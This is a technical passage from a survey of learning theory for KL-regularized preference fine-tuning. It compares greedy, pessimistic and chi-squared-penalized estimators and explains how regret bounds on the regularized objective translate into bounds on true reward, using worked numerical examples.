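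The data cover the comparator well, so poor coverage doesn't explain the failure. The soft optimum takes a rare action about seven times in a million, and the data contain thousands of examples of the main action. Liu's pessimistic estimator subtracts a penalty that is large for actions with few samples, so one lucky outcome can't make a rare action look best. Its regret bound tends to zero as n grows with H fixed. The pessimistic estimator in the simulations used a slightly different penalty, which the theorems don't cover. Its average regret reached 0.41 at 2,000 steps but was at most 0.05 from 20,000 steps upward.

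The result doesn't contradict the greedy theorem. Here γH corresponds to the reward range, and Liu's conditions imply γH/β ≥ 35. Since e^35 is about 10¹⁵, the greedy bound is uninformative whenever those conditions hold.

Thousands of rare responses make the failure almost certain, but one is enough to make it fairly likely. Suppose η = 40 and there are two responses, each with rewards of 0 or 1. The common response has reference probability 0.9995 and an average reward of 0.75, which the learner knows. The rare response has reference probability 0.0005, and the learner must decide whether its average reward is 0.5 (the true value) or 1. With probability 0.24, the rare response appears at least once in 2,000 labels and earns 1 every time. Maximum likelihood then estimates its average reward as 1, the greedy policy gives the rare response 92% of the time, and the regret is 0.40.

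The expected regret is therefore about 0.09, compared with 0.0001 for π_ref. For larger η, the rare response's probability can shrink in proportion to e^(−η/4) without reducing this regret, and the greedy learner still fails with a number of labels that grows as e^(η/4). At least with observed rewards, then, some exponential dependence on η comes from the greedy estimator itself and not just from a loose proof, even when the data cover the soft optimum almost perfectly.

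It is less clear whether the same holds for comparisons. Liu notes that Song and colleagues conjectured that the plug-in estimator fails under single-policy coverage in preference fine-tuning, but that the new instance establishes such a failure only for observed rewards. The mechanism seems likely to carry over, because a rare response that wins its only comparison also tends to get the highest fitted reward that the class allows.

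### Penalties with a strongly convex f

Changing the penalty can remove the exponential factor. An f-divergence measures the distance between π and π_ref as the average of f(w) under π_ref, where w = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) is the density ratio. KL uses f(w) = w log w, and the χ² divergence uses f(w) = (w − 1)². The function f is strongly convex if its second derivative is at least some constant α > 0 everywhere. The second derivative is always 2 for χ², but for KL it is 1/w, which approaches zero as w grows, so KL's f is not strongly convex.

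Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that a strongly convex f gives the 1/n rate with neither pessimism nor a coverage condition on the comparator. A short calculation explains why. Let q be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward under π_ref, and let s be the root-mean-square difference between the density ratios of the learned policy and the comparator, also under π_ref. Replacing the true reward with the fitted one changes the gap between the two policies' values by at most q·s. Under the fitted reward the learned policy is optimal, and strong convexity puts the comparator at least α·s²/(2η) below it. Therefore

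regret ≤ q·s − α·s²/(2η) ≤ η·q²/(2α).

The data come from π_ref, so q² is of order log N/n, and no coverage coefficient enters.

The same calculation gives another way to understand the greedy result for KL. Soft optima have density ratios w of at most e^η, and over that range the second derivative 1/w is at least e^(−η). Setting α = e^(−η) gives a regret of at most ½η · e^η · q². The exponential factor comes from the KL penalty's low curvature at large density ratios.

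A strongly convex penalty avoids the coverage problem partly because the learner is compared with a weaker policy. With χ² and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's density ratio to π_ref is at most 1 + η/2. Suppose η = 20 and π_ref gives one response with reward 1 once in a million times, while every other response has reward 0. The KL soft optimum gives the good response 99.8% of the time, while the χ² optimum gives it about 11 times in a million. A learner can approach the χ² optimum quickly without seeing the good response, because that policy rarely gives it.

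### Preference games

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) obtains a 1/n rate for KL-regularized games without pessimism or an exponential factor. It generalizes the game of Ye and colleagues by replacing the probability of winning with any bounded payoff that one player gains and the other loses. The learner fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game. Regret here is the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best responses.

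A best response in this game is a soft optimum whose exponents are η times the average payoffs, up to the contribution of π_ref. The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents, so payoff errors enter as squares without any conversion through density ratios. That still leaves errors on the learned policies, which the data may not cover. But a payoff error that helps one player hurts the other equally, so the errors that arise when both players deviate from equilibrium together cancel out. Only errors with one player at the true equilibrium remain. The resulting bound on the duality gap is of order

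(η + η³) · C_uni · log(N/δ)/n,

where N now counts candidate payoff functions.

At η = 10, η + η³ is 1,010, while the e^(8η) in the greedy theorem for general preferences is about 5 × 10³⁴. But the bound with η + η³ also depends on C_uni, which requires the data to cover every pair of policies in which one player follows its equilibrium policy and the other follows any policy. If the payoffs of different responses are unrelated, a response that π_ref gives one time in a million makes C_uni at least on the order of a million. The exponential bound can therefore be smaller when η is small and π_ref gives some responses this rarely.

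Zhang and colleagues also replace the exact equilibrium computation with self-play, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its policy to the other's current one. After T rounds, self-play adds an error of order η/√T. The constants in their lemmas are large enough that, at η = 1, bringing the added error below 0.01 takes about 5.8 million rounds.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar trade for online learning. It assumes that preferences depend on d known features of each response through an unknown matrix, which allows cyclic preferences. Its greedy learner's total regret over T rounds is at most of order η · d⁴ · (log T)²/C_min, where C_min measures how well an exploration policy covers the least-covered feature direction. The paper contrasts this with the online bound of Wu and colleagues, which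 needs no such exploration policy but grows as e^(9η).

Their proof works for any penalty that is strongly convex in the total difference between two policies' probabilities. KL meets this condition. But it fails the stricter condition on f, so the 1/n rate for χ² without a coverage condition doesn't carry over to KL. The number 1/C_min is at least d and can be far larger when some features rarely appear. Lee and colleagues leave extending their argument to a fixed dataset for future work.

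## The case that a KL penalty is too weak to replace pessimism

Huang and colleagues see the KL penalty only as a safeguard against an inaccurate reward model, so they judge it by true reward, J_0. They argue that it fails even when the data cover a good comparator, because it penalizes poorly covered responses too little. They add a χ² divergence to the penalty and get a guarantee like that of exact pessimism, while keeping the training loss almost as simple as DPO's.

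### An example that defeats every KL weight

For each n ≥ 2, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally likely prompts and four responses. The reward class contains only the true reward function and a second function that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses at the second prompt.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward, prompt 1 | True reward, prompt 2 | Rival reward, prompt 2 |
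|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/2 | ζ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare A | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 1/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here ζ = log 2/(2 log n), or 0.038 for n = 10,000. The comparator always gives the common response, so its density ratio is only 2.

For large n, the dataset contains neither rare response with probability about 0.14 (the paper proves at least 0.06). Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well. If the learner breaks the tie the wrong way and returns the soft optimum of the rival, its reward regret against the comparator is

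- at least 1/16 if η ≥ 2 log n;
- at least log 2/(16 log n), or about 0.043/log n, if η ≤ 2 log n.

With a weak penalty, the learner gives Rare B about half the time or more at the second prompt, where its true reward is 0. With a strong penalty, the learner can't fully exploit the small gap ζ at the first prompt and gives the common response at most two thirds of the time. The loss at the first prompt isn't an estimation error, since both reward functions agree there. The table shows the regrets for n = 10,000 when the learner has chosen the rival. The last row uses the remedy described below.

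| Penalty | η | Reward regret, prompt 1 | Reward regret, prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 2 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| KL | 9.2 (about the best) | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| KL | 100 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| KL plus χ² | 100 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The result needs the first prompt, because at the second prompt alone, η = log n would give a regret of about 1/√n. The logarithmic lower bound is also weak at moderate n, exceeding 1/√n only above about 66,000 comparisons. At a billion comparisons, however, the bound is 0.002, while 1/√n is 0.00003.

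The result also holds for RPO's loss, with any weight on the imitation term. Swapping the two rare responses doesn't change the average log-probability under π_ref, so the imitation term can't break the tie. A convex reward class would prevent this failure because it would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of ½. RPO would select that average because it makes the inner maximum smaller, and the resulting policy would rarely give either rare response. The example shows that the failure can occur when the maximum and minimum can't be exchanged. It doesn't establish that neural reward models, which are non-convex but far richer than a class of two functions, fail this way.

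An LCB reward would also avoid the failure, because it would lower the estimated rewards of both rare responses. The negative result applies to a KL penalty used in place of pessimism, whereas KL-PCB uses both.

### The logarithm and the ratio

Suppose that at the second prompt, a policy gives the common response half the time and Rare B the other half. The rival function overestimates this policy's reward by ½. With n = 10,000, the policy gives Rare B 10,000 times as often as π_ref does, but its KL divergence is only ½ · log 10,000 ≈ 4.6. At η = 100, the penalty is 0.046, less than a tenth of the overestimate. If Rare B were ten times rarer, the data would contain a tenth as many examples of it, but the penalty would rise by only 0.012.

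The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a better measure of the possible error. As before, w is the density ratio, Δ is the error of the fitted reward and q is its root-mean-square size under π_ref. Then

E_π[|Δ|] = E_π_ref[w · |Δ|] ≤ √(E_π_ref[w²]) · q = √C̄(π) · q,

where C̄(π) = E_π[w] is the average density ratio of π. With comparison data, the same argument applies to the error in reward differences between a response from π and one from π_ref.

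Huang and colleagues define D_χ²(π‖π_ref) as ½ · E_π_ref[(w − 1)²], half the χ² divergence used earlier. It equals (C̄(π) − 1)/2, so it directly measures how much a policy can magnify the reward error. For the half-and-half policy, C̄ is about 5,000 and q is 0.01 at that prompt, so the inequality bounds the error at 0.71. The actual error is 0.5. At η = 100, the χ² penalty is 25, which rules the policy out.

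In a follow-up, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that no algorithm can improve on the factor √C̄ · q by more than a constant in the worst case. They study a learner that can sample from π_ref and query an imperfect reward model when it answers a prompt. For any coverage level of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, they prove a worst-case lower bound of ¼ · √C̄ · q on reward regret. They also test Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, its accuracy rises with N and then falls. With a χ² penalty, implemented by rejection sampling, accuracy doesn't fall as N grows.

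### A one-line change to DPO

The remedy for training is to maximize

E_π[r̂] − (1/η) · [D_χ²(π‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_ref)].

Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|x) to zero gives

r̂(x, a) = (1/η) · (w + log w) + a constant for each prompt.

With KL alone, the term in brackets would be log w, as it is in DPO's loss. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, differs from DPO only in replacing log w with w + log w and in clipping the difference between the two responses' implied rewards to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

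The optimal policy under a KL penalty makes a response 1,000 times as likely as π_ref does if the response's reward is 6.9/η higher than that of a response with w = 1. Under the mixed penalty, the reward must be about 1,006/η higher. The mixed penalty therefore limits the optimal policy's density ratio to at most order 1 + ηR, whereas a KL penalty allows e^(ηR). In the two-prompt example with η = 100, Rare B has a probability of 0.0024 under the mixed penalty and nearly 1 under KL alone.

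The KL term has the technical purpose of keeping every probability positive. The χ² penalty alone has a finite slope at w = 0, so the optimal policy may assign some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails. The KL term prevents this because its slope contains log w, which goes to minus infinity as w approaches 0. The KL term's weight can be much smaller than the χ² term's without changing the guarantee.

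### The guarantee for true reward

The main theorem assumes that the policy class has M members, including the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and that the implied rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator π_c at once, J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C̄(π_c) · log(M/δ)/n) + C̄(π_c)/η + η · V² · e^(4R) · log(M/δ)/n.

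Choosing η for a particular comparator makes all three terms of order √(C̄(π_c)/n), apart from the reward range and the logarithm.

The proof uses the fact that χPO's policy maximizes the mixed objective under its own implied reward. Let q now be the root-mean-square error of the implied reward differences on pairs from π_ref. The regret has two parts. The first is the comparator's estimation error, at most q · √C̄(π_c), plus its penalty, which is of order C̄(π_c)/η. The second is due to the learned policy and is at most

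q · √C̄(π̂) − (C̄(π̂) − 1)/(2η) ≤ ηq²/2 + 1/(2η).

The penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error as π̂ moves away from π_ref. A KL divergence in its place could grow as slowly as the logarithm of C̄(π̂), and no comparable bound would follow. A proof for KL could instead use the largest possible density ratio, e^(ηR), but then η can grow only about as fast as log n, and the KL penalty leaves a loss of order 1/log n. The two-prompt example shows that a rate this slow can occur.

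The factor e^(2R) grows steeply with the reward range R, from 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. FREEHAND's corresponding factor κ grows from about 5 to about 150 over the same range. The larger exponent in e^(2R) is probably due to the wider clipping range. Huang and colleagues regard some exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

The best η also depends on the comparator's coverage, which the learner may not know. Without that knowledge, the learner can set η in proportion to √n, but the bound then scales with C̄ instead of √C̄. RPO has the same drawback. When a reward class generates the policy class, a single η achieves √C̄ for all comparators, but the paper leaves open how to find it from data.

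A two-stage version first fits a reward model and then optimizes a slightly modified χ² penalty. It removes V from the bound and can use unlabelled prompts in the second stage. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or protected by differential privacy.

The guarantee doesn't extend to general preferences under single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues construct two preference games, each with a minimax winner whose density ratio is at most 2. Every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of them, however large n is. A self-play version of χPO achieves a 1/√n rate if the data satisfy the condition C_uni described earlier, and a weaker condition can also suffice.

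### A summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds.

| η | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
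| 20 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO tolerates long training and weak regularization much better than DPO. But at the same η, its penalty is also stronger, and its policy stays much closer to π_ref in KL divergence. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the shape of the penalty from its strength. With η = 20 and one pass, the best setting for both methods, the difference is well within the error. A comparison at equal KL divergence would test the argument about shape more directly.

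*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods degrade more than methods that sample from the current policy because offline losses use only responses from other policies and therefore regularize incorrectly. It cites evidence that coverage and data quality don't convincingly explain the difference. The expected gradient of a weighted squared loss matches that of the KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy. Incorrect regularization may explain part of DPO's collapse in the table, but it can't explain the two-prompt example, where the learner returns the exact soft optimum of its fitted reward.

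### Why the 1/n theorems still hold

The example is consistent with the fast rate. Fix η = 2 and suppose again that the learner chooses the rival reward function. The regularized regret of its policy is then about 0.86/n, while its reward regret against the policy that always gives the common response hardly changes with n:

| Comparisons | Regularized regret | Reward regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.000086 | 0.076 |
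| 1,000,000 | 0.00000086 | 0.073 |

The two comparators differ most at the second prompt, where the soft optimum also gives the filler response and the other policy never does.

The coverage conditions therefore concern different policies. The policy that always gives the common response has a density ratio of 2 for every η. But at η = 2 log n, the soft optimum of the true reward gives Rare A about half the time at the second prompt, so its density ratio is about n. A bound of order ηC/n is then of order log n, which is uninformative. The regularized regret at that η is about ¼, so the KL-regularized learner also fails on the regularized objective, much as Liu's greedy learner does at low temperatures.

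The fast-rate theorems keep η fixed as n grows. But a learner who wants to match an arbitrary covered comparator in true reward has to increase η, because a fixed penalty leaves a loss that does not shrink as n grows. At η = 2 log n, the factor e^η in the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues is n², so the bound grows with n.

The same distinction reconciles two results about χ². Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for the χ²-regularized score, while Huang and colleagues prove a 1/√n rate for true reward. The last term of Huang and colleagues' bound is of order η/n, which gives a fast rate when η is fixed, but the bound also includes C̄(π_c)/η, which shrinks only if η grows. Balancing the two terms requires η of order √n, which gives regret of order 1/√n.

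## What a bound on one objective implies for the other

χPO falls back to the slow rate because a learner who cares about true reward has to let η grow with the data. That trade-off doesn't depend on the χ² penalty. It follows from the definitions of J_0 and J_η, so it applies to every KL-regularized method.

### The comparator's penalty

For every policy, J_0(π) = J_η(π) + (1/η) · KL(π‖π_ref). Write this equation for a comparator π_c and for the learned policy π̂, and subtract:

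J_0(π_c) − J_0(π̂) = J_η(π_c) − J_η(π̂) + (1/η) · [KL(π_c‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

No policy has a higher J_η than the soft optimum, so the first difference on the right is at most the regularized regret. The learned policy's divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only raise the bound:

reward regret ≤ regularized regret + (1/η) · KL(π_c‖π_ref).

Under a fast-rate theorem, the first term shrinks as 1/n. The second term is the comparator's own penalty, which doesn't depend on n, so at a fixed η it stays the same as more comparisons are collected.

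In the example with one good and one bad response, π_ref gives the good one with probability 0.2 and η is 2. The policy that always picks the good response has a penalty of 0.805. A regularized learner with unlimited data returns the soft optimum, whose reward regret against that policy is 0.351. The bound exceeds this regret by about 0.45. Of that gap, 0.237 is the soft optimum's penalty, and 0.216 is how far the policy that always picks the good response falls below the soft optimum in J_η.

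For one fixed problem, the comparator's penalty can overstate the loss much more than this. The soft optimum loses 4/(4 + e^η), which is only 0.0002 at η = 10, while the comparator's penalty is still 0.161. But whoever sets η in advance doesn't know how far apart the rewards are. If the good response is better by g instead of 1, the loss is 4g/(4 + e^(ηg)), which is at most 0.72/η over all g. If π_ref gives the good response one time in a million, the largest loss is 10.5/η for η above about 12, and the comparator's penalty is 13.8/η. A bound that holds for all rewards therefore can't replace the penalty with a term that shrinks faster than 1/η.

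The soft optimum favors a rare response only if its reward advantage exceeds roughly (log C)/η. For the one-in-a-million response at η = 20, that threshold is 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar bound for problems with several steps, where an entropy bonus of weight τ lowers the optimal policy's plain reward by at most τ · log A/(1 − γ). Here A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With one step, τ = 1/η and a uniform π_ref, this bound equals (log C)/η, because a policy that always gives the same response then has C = A.

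The gap is easiest to see when regret adds up over time. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total regularized regret of a learner that collects its own rewards over T rounds can grow only logarithmically in T. The paper also remarks that such a learner might still not have optimal ordinary regret. In the two-response example, a learner that plays the exact soft optimum for 10,000 rounds has zero total regularized regret, but its total reward regret against the policy that is always right is about 3,500.

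When the comparator is π_ref, the fast rate also applies to true reward, because π_ref has zero KL penalty. The learned policy's true reward falls below π_ref's by at most the regularized regret, and it is usually higher than π_ref's. In the example, the soft optimum exceeds π_ref by 0.212 in J_η, so any learner with regularized regret below 0.212 has a higher true reward than π_ref. Someone who only wants assurance that tuning did no harm can therefore use a fast-rate theorem directly.

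### The same comparator under a different score

A fast bound on J_η becomes a slow bound on J_0 even if the learner is compared with the soft optimum. This comparison is arguably fairer than one with the best response, which the learner's objective does not target.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a single prompt, two policies' expected rewards then differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2). Averaging over prompts can only help, since the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The earlier KL identity makes the average of KL(π̂‖π*_η) equal to η times the regularized regret, so

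J_0(π*_η) − J_0(π̂) ≤ √(η · regularized regret/2).

If the regularized regret is B/n, the right-hand side is √(ηB/(2n)). The table shows the conversion in the two-response example when the learner misjudges only the good response, whose true reward is 1.

| Estimated reward of the good response | Probability of giving it | Regularized regret | Loss in true reward | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
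| 0.90 | 0.602 | 0.0024 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 0.95 | 0.626 | 0.0006 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 1.10 | 0.693 | 0.0022 | −0.044 | 0.047 |

Halving the error from 0.10 to 0.05 divides the regularized regret by four but only halves the loss in true reward. The bound is nearly exact in both rows, so a sharper inequality wouldn't remove this difference.

In the first row of the decomposition, the learner loses 0.047 in reward but stays closer to π_ref, which lowers its penalty by 0.044. These changes nearly cancel in J_η, leaving a regret of only 0.0024. At the soft optimum, a small move toward π_ref lowers the penalty by about as much as it lowers the reward, because otherwise the soft optimum wouldn't maximize J_η. J_0 doesn't include the penalty, so it falls by the full 0.047.

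In the last row, the learner overrates the good response and gives it more often than the soft optimum does. As a result, its true reward J_0 is 0.044 higher than the soft optimum's, though its J_η is 0.0022 lower. If overestimates and underestimates of 0.1 were equally likely, the average loss in true reward would be only 0.0013. The square root is therefore a worst case over the direction of the error, and a greedy learner on a fixed problem may do much better on average.

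Such cancellation isn't guaranteed for KL-PCB, which underestimates rewards by design and underestimates rare responses most. As an example, we can reuse the earlier setting of observed rewards, 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, with a reward class rich enough for D² to reach its limits of 5 for the good response and 1.25 for the bad one. If the fitted reward is exactly right, the uncertainty bonus is the only source of error.

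| Labels | Regularized regret | Loss in true reward against the soft optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.00013 | 0.011 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0055 |

Four times as much data halves the loss in true reward. The algorithm actually converges at this slow rate here, even though its fit is perfect.

The conversion also works for several decision steps. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, restates the KL identity for whole trajectories, so that a policy's regularized regret is 1/η times the KL divergence between its trajectory distribution and that of the soft optimum. Pinsker's inequality then gives the same square root, multiplied by the effective horizon H because the total reward can be as large as H.

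### Weakening the penalty as the data grow

A learner can shrink the comparator's penalty by raising η, but this also raises the regularized regret, so the best η balances the two.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* bounds the regularized regret of a version of KL-PCB with a simpler bonus. The setting has observed rewards, S prompts and A responses, with no assumed relation between the rewards of different responses. The regret is at most of order ηSAC/n, up to logarithms, as long as η is below roughly √(n/(SAC)), where C is the density ratio of the soft optimum.

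Let the comparator be the policy that always gives the best response, and let C now be its density ratio. The soft optimum's ratio can't be higher. Its normalizing sum Z(x) is at least π_ref(best|x) · e^(η · best reward), so no response's ratio exceeds 1/π_ref(best|x), which is the comparator's ratio at that prompt. The bound therefore still holds with the comparator's C. The comparator's divergence from π_ref is at most log C, and the decomposition gives

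reward regret ≤ ηSAC/n + (log C)/η,

with the hidden constants and logarithms set to 1. The first term rises with η and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at η = √(n · log C/(SAC)), and its value there is

2 · √(SAC · log C/n).

This is the slow rate. It is derived from the published bound and is not itself a published theorem, but each step of the derivation holds for any bound of the form η/n.

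The two-response example has S = 1, A = 2 and C = 5, so SAC = 10. With n = 10,000, the best η is about 40 and the bound is about 0.08, half from each term.

| Labels | Bound at η = 2 | Bound at η = 40 | Bound at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.807 | 0.080 | 0.080 (η = 40) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.805 | 0.041 | 0.0080 (η = 401) |
| 100,000,000 | 0.805 | 0.040 | 0.00080 (η = 4,012) |

For any fixed η, once the first term is small, a hundred times more data barely reduces the bound. With the best η for each sample size, the same increase in data divides the bound by ten.

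The bound ηSAC/n applies only up to η = √(n/(SAC)), which is about 32, so the tuned η of 40 is slightly out of range. The tuned η always exceeds this limit when log C is above 1. Beyond the limit, the paper's bound stays at order √(SAC/n), about 0.032 here, however large η becomes. A learner can therefore keep raising η without loosening this bound until the comparator's penalty disappears. So the best guarantee for true reward that these theorems provide comes from removing the KL penalty. As η grows without limit, KL-PCB picks the response with the highest LCB reward, which is an ordinary pessimistic method.

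Without the LCB reward, tuning η gives a much weaker bound, because the factor e^η in the corrected greedy bound of Wu and colleagues means η can grow only about as fast as log n. For the two-response example with 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the best η gives a bound of 0.53 at a million comparisons and 0.28 at a hundred million. When true reward is the goal, the good rate in these bounds therefore comes entirely from pessimism rather than the KL penalty.

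Liu reaches the same conclusion in a setting with no coverage problem, where the learner can request samples of any action in any state. With a uniform π_ref, the regularized optimum is within (H · log A)/η of the unregularized one, so getting within ε of the best plain reward requires η of about (H · log A)/ε. Regularization this weak does not give the fast rate, and the required number of samples returns to order KH³/ε², where K is the number of state–action pairs. Maximizing plain reward directly is known to take the same number of samples, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues note that earlier analyses of algorithms with a KL penalty also remain at 1/ε² samples when they measure plain reward.

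Converting a looser fast bound to plain reward can give a much larger sample requirement. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* gives a pessimistic algorithm for episodes of H steps that needs order ηH⁷SAC/ε samples, with S now the number of states. The paper says that this guarantee is not directly comparable with the unregularized bound of order H⁴SC/ε², and that its fast rate doesn't contradict the 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward. If one compares them anyway by tuning η, the comparator's penalty is at most (H · log A)/η under a uniform π_ref, so η has to be of order (H · log A)/ε. The regularized guarantee then needs order H⁸SAC · log A/ε² samples. If both coverage coefficients are equal and stay fixed as η grows, this is larger than the unregularized requirement by a factor of H⁴ · A · log A, or about 230,000 for H = A = 10. Most of the difference probably comes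 from a loose analysis rather than from the penalty, but a 1/ε rate on J_η may still be a poor starting point for a guarantee on J_0.

The bound also depends on how the two steps are combined. One alternative bounds the soft optimum's loss by (log C)/η, then adds a bound on the learner's loss against the soft optimum from Pinsker's inequality. With a regularized regret of ηSAC/n, the second term is η · √(SAC/(2n)). Choosing η to balance the two terms gives a rate of only n^(−1/4), and at n = 10,000 the bound is 0.38, compared with 0.08 from the decomposition. The decomposition does better because it keeps the regularized regret to the first power. Pinsker's inequality is useful only when the comparator is the soft optimum.

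The tuning argument applies more narrowly than exact pessimism because it requires the comparator to be the policy that always gives the best response. Only then does the comparator's C bound the soft optimum's C. In the two-prompt example of Huang and colleagues, the data covered the comparator well but not the soft optimum at large η, so the regularized bound is uninformative there. FREEHAND's guarantee applies to that comparator without any such condition.

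### A lower bound carried across

The decomposition can also turn a lower bound on reward regret into a lower bound on regularized regret. If, for some η, a method had regularized regret of at most F/n on every problem whose best response has density ratio at most C, its reward regret on those problems would be at most F/n + (log C)/η. The paper on offline bandits cites an earlier result that no method can guarantee reward regret below order √(C/n).

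Both statements have to hold for every large n. Choose the n at which √(C/n) equals twice (log C)/η, which is n = Cη²/(4 · log²C). At that n, F/n must be at least (log C)/η, and therefore

F ≥ ηC/(4 · log C),

up to the constant in the lower bound. The constant in front of 1/n must therefore grow almost in proportion to η and to C, for any algorithm. Apart from log C, this agrees with the lower bound that Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved directly for the regularized score.

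### From true reward back to the regularized value

A guarantee on J_0 implies even less about J_η. Taking the soft optimum as comparator and rearranging the decomposition gives

regularized regret = J_0(π*_η) − J_0(π̂) + (1/η) · [KL(π̂‖π_ref) − KL(π*_η‖π_ref)].

A theorem about reward regret controls the first difference. Nothing in it limits how far π̂ moves from π_ref.

In the two-response example, a good reward maximizer soon learns to give the good response every time. From then on, its reward regret against the soft optimum is −0.351, and its regularized regret stays at 0.216 as n grows, because the policy already maximizes reward. Even a 1/n rate or zero regret on J_0 would not reduce the regularized regret.

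The four-response example of Zhu and colleagues is more extreme. Their pessimistic learner eventually picks the best response, response 4, even though it never appears in the data. If π_ref is the policy that produced those data, it gives response 4 probability zero. The learner's reward regret under J_0 is zero, but its KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, and so is its regularized regret under J_η.

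Ties cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose ten answers are equally good and π_ref chooses evenly among them. Always giving the same answer has zero regret under J_0, but its regularized regret is (log 10)/η, or 1.15 at η = 2. The offline bandit paper uses this difference in its lower-bound construction. A reward maximizer may pick any of the tied responses, while the soft optimum approaches π_ref restricted to the whole tied set as η grows. The two optimal policies can therefore need very different coverage. With 100 responses, 50 of them tied for best, and a uniform π_ref, a policy that always gives the same best response has C = 100, while the soft optimum's C approaches 2.

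A pessimistic method can remove the mismatch by including the penalty in both its objective and its score. Because the penalty is known exactly, the three-step inequality for exact pessimism still holds when the penalty is subtracted from every policy's value. On its own, however, the inequality gives only a slow rate for J_η, as it did for Xiong and colleagues.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) is a recent case in which the data are a language model's drafts and the user's corrections. The cost of a draft is the amount of editing it needs. The paper's theoretical learner fits a cost function, keeps a confidence set of functions close to the fit, and assigns each response its highest cost within the set. It then minimizes this pessimistic cost plus a KL penalty, and is compared with the soft optimum.

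The guarantee needs order

log(M/δ)/ε² + C̄ · d · log(N/δ)/ε²

samples for a regularized regret of ε. Here M and N count the candidate policies and cost functions, C̄ is the soft optimum's average density ratio, and d measures the complexity of the cost class. Since the cost estimate errs on one side, like KL-PCB's LCB reward, the squared-error argument might improve the second term. The theorem is an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a faster rate. Misra and colleagues left this learner out of their experiments because it is hard to implement.

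What a learner can reuse for both objectives is the reward estimate. Picking the response with KL-PCB's highest LCB reward gives a reward regret of at most twice the comparator's average bonus, which shrinks as 1/√n. The soft optimum of the same LCB reward is KL-PCB's usual output, with its 1/n rate for regularized regret. For the million labels in the earlier KL-PCB table, the two policies score as follows:

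| Policy computed from the same LCB reward | Reward regret against always the good response | Regularized regret at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response with the highest LCB reward | 0 | 0.216 |
| Soft optimum | 0.362 | 0.00013 |

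## How much regularization the 1/n rate requires

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* determines, up to logarithmic factors, how large n must be for the fast rate to begin at a given KL weight. The setting is that of the last section, with observed rewards for S prompts and A unrelated responses, and C is again the soft optimum's density ratio.

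The paper's two bounds on KL-PCB's regularized regret combine into one of order

min(ηSAC/n, √(SAC/n)).

The squared-error argument gives the first bound and the first-power argument gives the second. Both apply to the same policy, so we can use the smaller one. They are equal at n = η²SAC, where each is 1/η. The 1/n rate therefore starts only once the regret has fallen to about 1/η, the weight of the KL penalty. The corresponding bound on the number of labels needed for regret ε is SAC/(ε · max(ε, 1/η)).

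The table gives the threshold for SAC = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| η | Labels at which the rate changes, η²SAC | Regret at that point, 1/η |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

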